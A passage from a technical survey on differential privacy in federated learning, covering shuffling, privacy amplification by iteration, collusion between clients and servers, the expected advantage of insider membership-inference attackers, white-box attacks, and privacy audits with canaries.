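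Shuffling allows a compromise between accuracy and trust. For a count over n people, Capano and colleagues give errors that grow in proportion to √n with local noise and log n with shuffling, and do not grow with n when a trusted party adds the noise. If the server runs the shuffler or can read messages before they reach it, shuffling adds no privacy, and each client is protected only by its own noise. Clients who collude with the server can also identify their own messages, which leaves fewer messages to hide those of the other clients.

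### Credit for hidden models

A third kind of credit applies when the attacker sees only the final model. Noise from later training steps may then obscure the traces of records used earlier, an effect called privacy amplification by iteration. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the conditions for this effect. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, a training step cannot move two models further apart, so the difference that one record made to the model cannot grow, and later noise continues to obscure it. If the loss is also strongly convex, every step shrinks the difference.

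Under such conditions, the privacy loss stops growing as training goes on. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) compares two established analyses of this kind. In one, the bound rises and then levels off, and in the other it approaches its limit exponentially fast. The paper also presents a method that adds noise to the training objective instead of the individual steps. All three guarantees apply to a single released model and don't cover an observer who sees the whole training run.

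The value of hiding intermediate models is less clear for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed a loss function for which hiding them adds no privacy. The parameters store a running total of the evidence about the target record, and the gradient at each step adds the newest evidence to it. The final model thus contains everything that the whole sequence would have revealed. *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (2024) nevertheless gives bounds that level off for non-convex losses, in noisy versions of FederatedAveraging and a related algorithm. The two results can both be right, because Annamalai's example rules out a theorem that covers all losses but not one with further conditions.

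Cebere and colleagues studied the same question by letting an attacker choose the target's gradients before training began. When the target's gradient entered every step, the final model leaked as much as the standard accounting allows, so hiding the intermediate models gave no extra privacy. When it entered only some steps, the result depended on the batch size. With batches that were large relative to the noise, an attacker who also designed the loss could again cause the maximum leakage the accounting allows. With small batches, they found strong evidence that hiding the intermediate models does add privacy, though not as much as in the convex case.

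Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, observe that a trainer can often enforce the hidden setting by computing the gradients itself and publishing no intermediate models. A federation cannot do this, because its clients cannot train without the current model. The credit may be valid for someone who downloads the finished model, but not for a client who saved the model from each round.

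A federation hides models from the server in one case. In FederatedAveraging, a hospital may take many local steps in a round, and the server has only the models from the start and end of the round. Whether hiding the intermediate models justifies a stronger privacy guarantee depends on how the hospital trains. If it uses all its records in every local step, the target's gradient enters each step, and Cebere and colleagues found no benefit from hiding the models in that case.

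### Clients who subtract their own noise

If each client added a share of the noise, a curious client knows its own share and can subtract it from the published sum. Colluding clients can subtract all of theirs. Suppose 100 clients each add noise of variance σ²/100 and half of them collude. The remaining variance is σ²/2, so the standard deviation falls to about 71% of the planned value. In the formula that Heikkilä and colleagues use for Gaussian noise, ε is inversely proportional to the standard deviation. A planned ε of 0.5 therefore becomes about 0.71, and the third cap rises from 0.24 to 0.34.

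Small federations are more exposed. One curious client among 100 reduces the standard deviation of the noise by only 0.5%, but one of four hospitals reduces it by 13%, and three of the four together reduce it by half.

The clients can compensate by adding larger shares of noise. To withstand t colluders among n clients, Capano and colleagues require each client to add noise with a variance of at least σ²/(n − t). If s clients might also drop out without contributing their noise, the divisor becomes n − t − s. Heikkilä and colleagues use n − t − 1, which allows for one curious client even when nobody colludes. Under the first formula, protecting 100 clients against 50 colluders doubles the variance of the noise in the sum if everyone is honest. Protecting them against 99 requires every client to add noise with the full variance σ². In tests by Capano and colleagues on small image classifiers,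 preparing for all but one client to collude reduced accuracy by as much as 70 percentage points. Most of the federated systems in their survey that add noise to gradients do not account for collusion.

Some protocols prevent clients from knowing the noise they add. For example, a client may receive several encrypted noise values from others and pick one without being able to read it. *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (2022) describes a protocol of this type in which colluders cannot subtract their exact noise but can still subtract an average or a guess. The extra encryption adds a lot of overhead. Capano and colleagues found such protocols only in systems that add noise once, to the finished model, rather than at every step.

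Collusion between clients and the server is worse. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) considers a scheme in which the server adds noise to an encrypted global model before the clients inspect it. If the server colludes with clients, they can subtract that noise. If all but one client collude, they can also subtract their own updates, which leaves the honest client's update with no noise. When each client supplies its own encrypted noise, the honest client's share remains, but the total is less than planned.

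Pairwise masks fail in the same situation, because the honest client agreed each of its masks with one of the colluders, who together know them all. *Differentially Private Secure Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning in Financial Applications* (2020) therefore has each client add its own noise as well as the masks, so that even n − 1 colluders recover only noisy parameters.

### A server that breaks the rules

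A dishonest server can create its own colluders. In the attack Boenisch and colleagues describe, the server registers fake devices and selects them for a round together with one real user. The fake devices send zeros, so secure aggregation works as designed but the sum it delivers is the real user's update. If 100 users were each supposed to add a share of the noise, the noise in that update has a tenth of the planned standard deviation. The server can also alter the model beforehand so that the user's gradients reveal more of the data.

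The server needs to attack in only a few rounds, so the finished model can still perform well and the attack may go unnoticed. Boenisch and colleagues point out that Google researchers once placed 189 fake devices in the training system for the Gboard keyboard for a study. They also think a few colluding employees could plausibly carry out an attack, since two or three people can often approve a change to a company's code.

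Full local noise withstands this attack, and Boenisch and colleagues recommend it for users who do not trust the server, despite the loss of accuracy. If a client clips its gradients and adds sufficient noise itself, the protection holds even when the client is alone in a round or the server has altered the model. As Annamalai notes, clipping limits each record's effect whatever the loss function. But the client must control these steps itself, because it cannot rely on noise that the server's own software is supposed to add. It must also keep its own count of rounds so that the server cannot exceed the agreed number.

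*Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a dishonest server can infer membership despite local noise. Each client adds noise to its records before computing any gradients. The server adds two specially designed layers to the model. The first compares each record with the target, and the second activates one neuron only if the two are nearly identical. If the neuron activates, a specific number in the client's gradient is nonzero, and the server uses that number to infer whether the client holds the target record.

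Without noise, this attack is always right. With noise, it can fail because the target moves too far from its original value to activate the neuron, or because another record moves close enough to activate it. When the number of possible noisy values is very large, the second error is rare. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the attack's advantage is then at least about 1 − P, where P is the probability that the noise moves the target out of range.

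They also prove that no dishonest server in this setting can have an advantage above (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is the third cap with δ = 0, because everything the altered model computes is post-processing of the noisy records. Their attack came close to perfect accuracy as ε approached 6, where the cap allows 99.8%. This result should worry anyone relying on ε = 6, but it does not show that the guarantee failed.

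A second attack in the same paper, which uses the attention layers of an image model, seems harder to reconcile with the cap. Its accuracy approached 100% at ε = 3, where the cap is 95.3%. This is probably because the noise was added separately to each patch of an image, so that ε = 3 describes the privacy of a patch and not of the whole image. One of the attacked models divides an image into 49 patches. If each patch has ε = 3, adding these values gives the whole image an ε of up to 147, where the cap is practically 100%.

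## The expected advantage of an insider who knows all but one record

The caps derived from ε and δ must hold for every mechanism with those parameters, including the most revealing one. DP-SGD is one such mechanism, and its noise has a known shape, so its designers can calculate how often the best attacker would succeed. *Quantifying Identifiability to Choose and Audit ε in Differentially Private Deep Learning* (Bernau, Keller and colleagues, 2021) does this for an attacker who knows all but one training record and watches the training from inside. At ε = 2.2 and δ = 0.001, the expected advantage is 0.23, while the third cap allows 0.80.

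### The attacker's position

The attacker plays Game 2, or its add-or-remove variant, but sees the noisy gradient from every round as well as the finished model. The attacker also knows the model's architecture, the learning rate, the clipping length and the amount of noise. The two possible training sets are D, which contains the target record, and D′, which omits it or replaces it with another record.

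Bernau and colleagues argue that a data owner in a federation can be an insider who knows all but one record. Like every participant, it receives the joint update in each round. The other records are harder to obtain, but the paper argues that developers often add their own records to a public dataset, in which case an attacker already has most of the training data. Although this does not describe four hospitals with private records, the result still gives them an upper limit, as long as the records are independent of one another.

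### From noisy gradients to a belief

With all the records and the current model to hand, the attacker can compute the exact clipped gradient for each dataset. The noisy gradient r must be one of these two plus Gaussian noise. Let p(r) be the probability density of r if the owner used D, and p′(r) the density if the owner used D′. An attacker who at first thinks the two datasets equally likely should then believe in D with probability

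β = p(r)/(p(r) + p′(r)) = 1/(1 + p′(r)/p(r)).

This is the attacker's posterior belief. If the noise is independent across rounds, the ratios for each round multiply, so the attacker only has to keep a running total of their logarithms.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the gradient is 0 without the target and 0.2 with it. If the attacker sees 1.3 in the first round, the logarithm of p/p′ is 0.2 × (1.3 − 0.1) = 0.24, and the attacker's belief that the target is present rises from 0.50 to 0.56. If the attacker then sees −0.6 in the second round, the logarithm changes by 0.2 × (−0.6 − 0.1) = −0.14, and the belief falls to 0.52.

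Differential privacy with δ = 0 requires p(r) to be at most e^ε · p′(r) for every r. The belief therefore cannot exceed

1/(1 + e^(−ε)),

where ε is the sum over all the rounds. This is the limit of Kazan and colleagues for an attacker who starts at 50%. Bernau and colleagues suggest using it backwards to choose ε. A data owner who wants no attacker to become more than 90% sure of anyone's membership would set ε to ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2.

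### The nearer of two Gaussians

The attacker's best guess is the dataset they believe is more likely. The two Gaussian densities have the same shape and differ only in their centres, so this is always the dataset whose exact gradient is closer to the noisy one. Only the noisy gradient's position along the line through the two exact gradients matters, even though a gradient may have thousands of coordinates, because noise perpendicular to that line is equally likely under both datasets.

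Let μ be the distance between the two exact gradients divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The midpoint between them is then μ/2 standard deviations from each, and the verdict is wrong only if the noise carries the observation past it. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The true-positive rate is Φ(μ/2) and the false-positive rate is 1 − Φ(μ/2), so the expected advantage is

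2Φ(μ/2) − 1.

The expected advantage is an average over the random noise. The insider's rule always picks the likelier dataset, so no other rule has a higher average.

In one step of DP-SGD, clipping limits μ to at most 1/σ for add-or-remove neighbours and 2/σ for replace-one neighbours. With σ = 5 and add-or-remove neighbours, μ is 0.2 and the expected advantage is 0.08.

### Growth with the number of rounds

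Each further round gives the attacker another noisy observation of the same record. Over k rounds, the evidence for the right dataset grows in proportion to k, but its random fluctuation grows only in proportion to √k. The signal-to-noise ratio for the whole run is therefore √k times the ratio for one round. Dong, Roth and Su (2019) proved more generally in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* that, when the ratio varies between rounds, the total μ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the rounds' ratios, even if each round's computation depends on what earlier rounds released.

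For a ratio of 0.2 in each round, the totals are:

| Rounds | μ for the whole run | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.68 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.95 |

Dong and colleagues describe μ = 0.5 (an advantage of 0.20) as reasonably private, μ = 1 (0.38) as borderline and μ = 3 (0.87) as basically non-private. By that standard, the training in the table becomes borderline after 25 rounds. To run 100 rounds and keep the advantage at 0.08, the hospitals would need to add ten times as much noise in every round.

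### From ε and δ to μ

Organisations usually publish ε and δ, not μ. To express the expected advantage in these terms, Bernau and colleagues use the classical rule for Gaussian noise, which sets the standard deviation to Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, where Δ is the largest shift that one record can cause. Dividing Δ by this standard deviation gives μ = ε/√(2 ln(1.25/δ)), and the expected advantage becomes

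2Φ(ε/(2√(2 ln(1.25/δ)))) − 1.

At ε = 2.2 and δ = 0.001, the square root is 3.78, μ is 0.58 and the expected advantage is 0.23.

The weak point is the classical rule. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, point out that its proof covers only ε below 1, and they derive the exact condition for any ε. In terms of μ, Gaussian noise gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy exactly when

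Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2) ≤ δ.

At ε = 2.2 and δ = 0.001, this condition allows μ up to about 0.75, which gives an expected advantage of about 0.29. The formula that Bernau and colleagues present as a tight bound is correct for noise that follows the classical rule, but the advantage can exceed it under other Gaussian mechanisms with the same ε and δ. A hospital that set its noise by the exact condition and then used their formula to estimate the advantage would understate it by about a fifth.

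Here the classical rule adds more noise than the guarantee needs, but at large ε it adds too little. For example, when ε = 10 and the target δ is 0.001, the true δ is about 0.0034.

The next table compares the two Gaussian calculations with the general caps at δ = 0.001, for three of the ε values that Bernau and colleagues used.

| ε | Bernau and colleagues' formula | Exact Gaussian condition | Third cap | Yeom and colleagues' cap |
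|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2.2 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 8.03 |
| 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 98.5 |

Even with the exact condition, the expected advantage is far below the third cap. Balle and Wang show that if the owner trains on D, the logarithm of p/p′ is Gaussian with mean μ²/2 and standard deviation μ. For μ = 0.75, the mean is 0.28 and the standard deviation 0.75, so the logarithm reaches 2.2 only when the noise is more than 2.5 standard deviations from its average. The third cap is higher because it has to allow for mechanisms like the survey respondent's coin tosses, where every answer is as revealing as ε permits.

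The same distribution shows that the attacker's belief can exceed its limit more often than Bernau and colleagues state. For positive δ, they say the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. But with just enough noise for ε = 2.2 and δ = 0.001, the belief passes 0.90 in about 0.5% of training runs on D, which is five times δ. Differential privacy permits this because δ limits only how far the probability of these revealing outputs under D exceeds e^ε times their probability under D′.

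The formula also shows what an insider gains by subtracting its own share of the noise. If the four hospitals each add a quarter of the variance and the planned μ for the whole run is 0.75, one curious hospital raises μ to 0.87 and its expected advantage from 0.29 to 0.33. If three hospitals collude against the fourth, μ is 1.5 and the expected advantage is 0.55.

### The experiments

Bernau and colleagues tested their prediction on small neural networks, using 100 images from MNIST, 1,000 records from Purchase-100 (customers' shopping histories) and 1,000 from Adult (census records). Each training run had 30 steps and used every record in every step, so none of the privacy came from random sampling. The clipping length was 3. They chose the record least like the others as the target, or the most dissimilar pair for replace-one, to make the two possible gradients differ as much as possible.

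They set ε to 2.2 and δ to one over the number of records, which is 0.01 for MNIST and 0.001 for the other two. For each setting, they trained the model 1,000 times and counted how often the simulated attacker identified the correct dataset. They also compared scaling the noise to global sensitivity, the largest shift that one record could cause in any dataset, with scaling it to local sensitivity, the largest shift that one record could cause in the dataset actually used.

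| Noise scaled to | Neighbours | MNIST | Purchase-100 | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global sensitivity | Add-or-remove | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Global sensitivity | Replace-one | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Local sensitivity | Add-or-remove | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Local sensitivity | Replace-one | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Predicted advantage | | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

With 1,000 runs, each measured advantage has a standard error of about 0.03. The values of 0.24 and 0.25 for Purchase-100 are therefore consistent with the predicted 0.23, and most of the results for local sensitivity also differ from the prediction by no more than chance could explain.

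The results for global sensitivity depend on how far the target actually shifts the gradient. With add-or-remove neighbours on MNIST and Purchase-100, the target's gradient was usually at least as long as the clipping length, so the shift was as large as the noise was calibrated for and the attacker did about as well as predicted. On Adult the gradients were shorter. Under replace-one, the noise is calibrated for two gradients of length 3 that point in opposite directions and are therefore 6 apart, but the actual pairs were closer together. The advantage of 0.10 on Purchase-100 implies that the actual distance was less than half the assumed distance.

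The attacker rarely became confident. Its average final belief in the right dataset was only slightly above 0.5, and its belief passed 0.90 in at most 4 of 1,000 runs. This frequency never exceeded δ in the experiments, although the theory doesn't guarantee that.

Bernau and colleagues also ran Yeom and colleagues' loss-threshold attack in the same setting. The attacker with the gradients did markedly better on all three datasets and at every ε they tried. The loss attacker neither saw the gradients nor knew the other records, so this comparison does not show how much each contributed to the difference.

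In the experiments, one program trained one model on one dataset, and the simulated attacker read the gradients. There was no federation, so the experiments give no evidence about hospitals that take several local steps before sending an update, each add a share of the noise, or treat different kinds of patients. If a hospital takes several local steps, the calculation of μ must instead use the largest shift that one record can cause in the whole update. Clipping the separate gradients does not by itself limit that shift to C.

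### Why noise scaled to local sensitivity is not enough

Local sensitivity never exceeds global sensitivity, so noise scaled to it is weaker or equal and the model is usually more accurate. Computing it exactly for a neural network is difficult because the gradients change with the model at each step. Bernau and colleagues approximated it by finding the most dissimilar record once, before training, and measuring its effect on the gradient at every step. They chose a similarity measure to suit each dataset. On the MNIST images, for example, comparing the structure of two pictures worked, but measuring the distance between their pixels did not.

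Noise scaled this way does not by itself give differential privacy, because the amount of noise depends on the data. Suppose one unusual patient has a gradient of length 3 and no other patient's is longer than 1. If the noise's standard deviation is five times the length of the longest gradient, it is 15 with this patient and 5 without. An observer who sees 10,000 coordinates of the noise can estimate its standard deviation to within about 1%, which is enough to tell whether the patient's record is in the data.

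Bernau and colleagues acknowledge that differential privacy holds for noise scaled to global sensitivity. They say that scaling noise to local sensitivity narrows the protection to the actual dataset and its neighbours. Their simulated attacker assumed the same amount of noise under both datasets, so the experiments do not measure how much the noise level would reveal. Only the table's global sensitivity rows describe training with a differential privacy guarantee.

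### Confident hits behind a modest average

An expected advantage of 0.29 comes from an attacker who answers every time and is often wrong. At μ = 0.75, this attacker recognises 65% of members and wrongly flags 35% of non-members. A more cautious attacker can say "member" only when the evidence is strong. Dong and colleagues give the highest true-positive rate for any chosen false-positive rate under Gaussian noise, which is

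TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The table shows it for μ = 0.75, next to the limit that follows from ε = 2.2 and δ = 0.001 alone.

| False-positive rate | Highest true-positive rate at μ = 0.75 | Limit from ε and δ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 30% | 90% |
| 35% | 65% | 93% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker recognises only about 1% of members. But if members and non-members are equally common, about nine in ten of the records the attacker labels as members are members. A few nearly certain answers may be more useful than many doubtful ones to the insurer looking for patients with HIV. The patient's exposure also depends on luck, because the same record would expose the patient in about one training run in a hundred and give the attacker no strong evidence in most runs. After 100 rounds at a ratio of 0.2 each,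 μ is 2 and the true-positive rate at the same false-positive rate is 14%.

The last column shows how much a single pair of ε and δ can overstate the risk. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the pair allows three times as many hits as the noise does, though at the lowest false-positive rate it is almost exact. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) therefore argues for reporting μ, from which a reader can calculate the whole curve.

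*Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) examines a danger of setting the noise by the average advantage. For DP-SGD with 10,000 steps that each sample 0.1% of the records, calculating the advantage directly kept it below a chosen target with up to 3.5 times less noise than choosing ε from the third cap. Less noise makes the model more accurate, but it also lets the cautious attacker correctly identify more members.

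For example, the third cap on the advantage is 0.5 at ε = ln 3, with δ close to 0. At a false-positive rate of 10%, that ε limits the true-positive rate to 30%, while Gaussian noise chosen only to keep the expected advantage at 0.5 (μ = 1.35) allows 53%. Kulynych and colleagues recommend choosing an acceptable true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate and setting the noise to meet it. In one of their tests, which adapted the language model GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews, setting the noise this way raised accuracy by 18 percentage points over the standard method for the same limit on the attacker.

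### Training on random samples

Bernau and colleagues' experiments used all the records in every step, but most training uses a small random sample each time. If the attacker cannot see whose records are in the sample, each observation comes from a mixture that is usually the noise alone and occasionally the noise plus the target's gradient, so the two-Gaussian formula no longer applies exactly.

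Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference Attacks*, replace this mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same average. For T steps that each include a record with probability q, their estimate of the highest advantage is

2Φ(q√T/σ) − 1.

This is the earlier formula with μ = 2q√T/σ. The 2 comes from their use of replace-one neighbours, and the factor q reflects how often the target takes part. Like Bernau and colleagues, they assume an attacker who knows the other records and sees every intermediate model. They consider this a strong assumption in general but think it might hold in federated learning.

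The formula can be used to choose q and σ before a training run. To keep the advantage below 0.02 over 5,000 steps, q must be at most about 0.00035σ, so a noise multiplier of 2 allows samples of up to 0.07% of the records. Cherubin and colleagues also applied the formula to networks trained on the full Adult and Purchase datasets, with 32,561 and 197,324 records. For Adult, an ε of about 0.5 corresponded to an advantage of about 0.10, compared with the 0.24 that the third cap would allow. They call 0.10 a relatively high risk for an ε that most people would consider extremely safe.

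The numerical tests support the formula better than the proof does. Cherubin and colleagues prove that the error from replacing the mixture with one Gaussian is bounded by a quantity proportional to √(qT)/σ. This is larger than the q√T/σ in the formula by a factor of 1/√q, which is 100 when q is 0.0001, so the theorem alone guarantees little when q is small. They also tested the formula against a numerical accountant, a program that computes the privacy guarantee almost exactly. With q = 0.001 and σ of at least 1, the formula was within 0.01 of the accountant's result for up to 50 passes through the data and within about 0.02 for 100. The error was large when σ was below 1, and they advise against using the formula there. Kulynych and colleagues similarly warn that Gaussian approximations for long training runs can overstate privacy, and they compute the attacker's curve numerically instead.

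Low false-positive rates need separate treatment here too, because the advantage gives only a loose limit on the true-positive rate there. Cherubin and colleagues show that when members are no more common than non-members, the true-positive rate is at most the false-positive rate plus the advantage. In an example with q = 0.0001, σ = 2 and 50 passes through the data, the advantage is 0.028. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the true-positive rate is therefore at most 12.8%, close to the limit of 11.3% from a full calculation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the sum gives a limit of 3.8%, while the full calculation gives 1.2%.

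All of these figures depend on keeping the sample secret. In the last example, the target takes part in about 50 of the 500,000 steps, and in each its replacement can shift the gradient by one standard deviation of the noise. An insider who knew which steps they were could ignore the rest, so μ would be about √50, or 7.1, and the expected advantage would be above 0.99 instead of 0.028.

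## How well white-box attacks and audits do in practice

The calculations so far concern the best possible attacker. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, tested actual insider attacks. The federations they attacked had four clients and trained without differential privacy, so their results show the risk that noise is meant to remove.

### Gradients from several rounds

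The attacker runs the target record through copies of the model saved from five different rounds and computes the output, loss and gradient for each. Training pushes the gradients on training records towards zero, so a small gradient suggests that the record is a member. A single neural network takes the results from all five rounds and estimates the probability of membership, so it can also use the way the gradient changes over time. To train this network for the attack on CIFAR-100, Nasr and colleagues used 15,000 images they knew to be members and 5,000 they knew to be non-members, so the attack assumed a lot of prior knowledge.

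The table gives attack accuracies for DenseNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100. The tests used equal numbers of members and non-members, so the advantage is twice the accuracy minus one.

| Attacker | Accuracy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Client that only watches | 72.2% | 0.44 |
| Server that only watches | 79.2% | 0.58 |
| Server that isolates a client | 84.3% | 0.69 |
| Server that isolates a client and raises the loss on the target | 87.3% | 0.75 |

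A server isolates a client by withholding the other clients' updates from it. The client's model is then never combined with theirs, so it keeps more traces of the client's own records. To test whether the client holds a particular record, the server changes the parameters to raise the model's loss on that record. The client's next training pass sharply reduces the loss if the client holds the record and changes it little otherwise.

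Attacks were most accurate when they used late training rounds. On AlexNet, an older image classifier, a passive server guessed membership correctly 57.4% of the time using five rounds up to the 25th, and 85.1% of the time using five rounds between the 100th and the 300th. A passive client's accuracy fell from 89.0% in a federation of two to 67.2% in one of five, because each client's data had less effect on the average.

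The clients' records were drawn at random from one dataset, so the clients were not heterogeneous and the third cap applies. If a replace-one guarantee with ε below about 1.3 had covered every update, the passive server could not have reached its advantage of 0.58.

*Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) reports that LiRA, a later attack that needs only black-box access, outperforms this one. LiRA trains many reference models, some with the target record and some without, and checks whether the real model's loss on that record is closer to the losses of the first group or the second.

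Researchers have rarely tested newer gradient attacks against noisy federated training. *FinP* (2025) includes a server that compares each client's raw update with the target's gradient in every round. However, its experiments with DP-SGD noise measure source inference, the task of working out which client holds a record. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) tests an attack that combines several membership signals, using federated genomic models at three levels of differential privacy, and describes the lack of tests of combined attacks as a gap in the literature. Most evidence on gradient attacks against noisy training comes from audits, in which the attacker works for the people checking the privacy guarantee.

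### Whether parameters reveal more than the loss

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) proved in *White-box vs Black-box* that, under certain assumptions, the loss already contains everything useful for membership inference, so an insider gains little from access to the parameters. The argument is simplest for an attacker who knows every training record except the one being tested.

They assume that training produces parameters θ with probability proportional to e^(−L(θ)/T), where L(θ) is the total loss on the training records and T measures how random the training is. Adding a target record z multiplies this expression by e^(−ℓ(θ, z)/T), where ℓ(θ, z) is the model's loss on z, and then rescales the result so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The rescaling factor is the same for every θ. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with and without z, is therefore

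(τ − ℓ(θ, z))/T,

where τ is roughly the loss on z that is typical of models trained without it. The parameters affect the result only through the loss. If τ is 1.2, T is 0.5 and the model's loss on the record is 0.5, the logarithm is 1.4, and an attacker who started at even odds should be 80% sure that the record is a member.

The attacker must still estimate τ separately for each record, because some records are easy for any model to predict. Yeom and colleagues' attack is a cruder version of the same test because it uses one threshold for all records.

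The theorem assumes that the records are independent draws from one population and that an independent coin toss decides whether each one is a member. Suri and colleagues object to a further assumption, that the probability of a set of parameters depends only on the training loss. That assumption holds for a training method that adds carefully chosen noise and shrinks its steps towards zero. But ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes larger steps, stops after a finite number, and gets its randomness from the choice of records for each step.

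Suri and colleagues derived a different formula for ordinary training that has settled near a minimum of the loss. Besides the loss, it includes how far the target record would pull the parameters from their current values and how closely this pull aligns with that of the other records. To compute these two terms, an attacker needs the parameters, the gradients of the other records, and the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the minimum. The derivation also assumes, among other things, that removing one record leaves the Hessian unchanged.

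They turned the formula into an attack and compared it with LiRA on small models trained without noise. The AUC in the table is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | AUC, LiRA | AUC, attack with parameters | Members found at 1% false positives, LiRA | Members found at 1% false positives, attack with parameters |
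|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 0.644 | 0.703 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| MNIST, odd or even digits | 0.568 | 0.542 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, photographs of clothes | 0.578 | 0.594 | 3.0% | 4.1% |

Access to the parameters helped a lot on the shopping records and hardly at all on the images. Part of the gain could have come from the attacker's knowledge of every other training record, which LiRA lacks. Suri and colleagues checked this on a smaller version of Purchase-100 by giving a loss-based attack the same knowledge. It reached an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for their attack, so the parameters did help. Their attack became much weaker without knowledge of the other records, so it suits an auditor or the insider considered by Bernau and colleagues better than a hospital that knows only its own patients.

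The dispute still affects which attacks researchers test. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) considers only black-box attacks, on the grounds that they are nearly as effective as white-box attacks and that real attackers seldom see a model's parameters. In federated learning, however, every client sees the parameters. Sablayrolles and colleagues' theorem also concerns a single trained model, so even where its assumptions hold, an insider may still learn something from the models and updates of earlier rounds.

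### From hits and false alarms to a lower bound on ε

A privacy audit runs an attack on purpose and calculates the smallest ε that is compatible with its success. The auditor usually inserts a canary, which is a record or gradient made to be easy to detect, and tries to tell whether it was used in training. The following example uses the formula that Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* for audits with many training runs:

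1. The auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it.
2. The attack answers "present" for 600 of the first group and 50 of the second. The true-positive rate is 0.60 and the false-positive rate is 0.05.
3. The auditor allows for luck. With 95% confidence, the real false-positive rate is at most 0.065 and the real true-positive rate is at least 0.569.
4. Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. For a small δ, ε must therefore be at least ln(0.569/0.065), or about 2.2.

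The same calculation for the "absent" answers gives 0.8, and the auditor reports the larger value. That value would disprove a claim by the developers that ε = 1, but it would neither confirm nor refute a claim that ε = 8, because a better attack might give a larger value.

The auditor uses the two rates separately because the advantage alone gives a weaker lower bound on ε. Here the advantage is at least 0.504, so the third cap implies only that ε is at least 1.1. The number of runs also limits the bound. Even if the attack had made no mistakes in all 2,000 runs, the bound would be only about 5.6, because the auditor could not rule out a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

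An auditor who knows that the noise is Gaussian can get much more from the same counts. *Beyond Membership* first converts the rates into a signal-to-noise ratio,

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(1 − TPR),

and then applies the exact condition for Gaussian noise. In the example, μ is at least 1.69, which corresponds to an ε of about 8.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The direct method gave 2.2 because it used only what happened at one false-positive rate. The Gaussian method infers the rest of the curve, including rare and very revealing outputs that 2,000 runs may never have produced. That inference is only as good as the assumption about the noise.

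### Why inserted gradients come closest

The theoretical ε for DP-SGD covers the case where the target's gradient has the full clipping length C in every step it takes part in, and the attacker sees the noisy result of each step and can separate the target's contribution from everyone else's. Real records seldom fit this case, because a record's gradient shrinks as the model learns the record and partly overlaps with the gradients of similar records. In experiments by Bernau and colleagues, shorter gradients alone reduced the attacker's advantage.

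An auditor can avoid both problems by inserting a gradient directly. This gradient usually has the value C in one coordinate and 0 in all the others. It keeps its full length whatever the model has learned, and the auditor needs to read only one coordinate of each noisy sum.

Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, calculate how clearly such a canary stands out by summing its coordinate over T steps, each of which includes it with probability q. With C = 1, the canary raises the sum by qT on average, and the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√T, so the ratio of signal to noise is q√T/σ. For one of their settings, with T = 2,500, q = 0.0819 and σ = 2.62, this ratio is 1.56, and an attacker who picked the likelier answer each time would have an advantage of about 0.56.

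The calculation requires the real training records to contribute nothing to the canary's coordinate. Agrawal and colleagues checked this by comparing the totals for absent canaries with simulated pure noise. The two matched except at the extremes, where there were few observations.

### Audits in a single training run

Training thousands of large models is too expensive, and repeating a whole federation's training is harder still. Steinke and colleagues showed in 2023 that an auditor could instead use a single run, tossing a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it. The auditor then guesses which canaries were included, and a high share of correct guesses implies a high ε. Mahloujifar and colleagues later used the same idea to obtain tighter bounds.

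The guesses all come from one model and may affect one another, so the auditor cannot treat them as independent trials. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) improved the bounds, but on real training tasks with 10,000 canaries they remained below the theoretical ε. Xiang and colleagues point out that the paper's tight results also required independent guesses.

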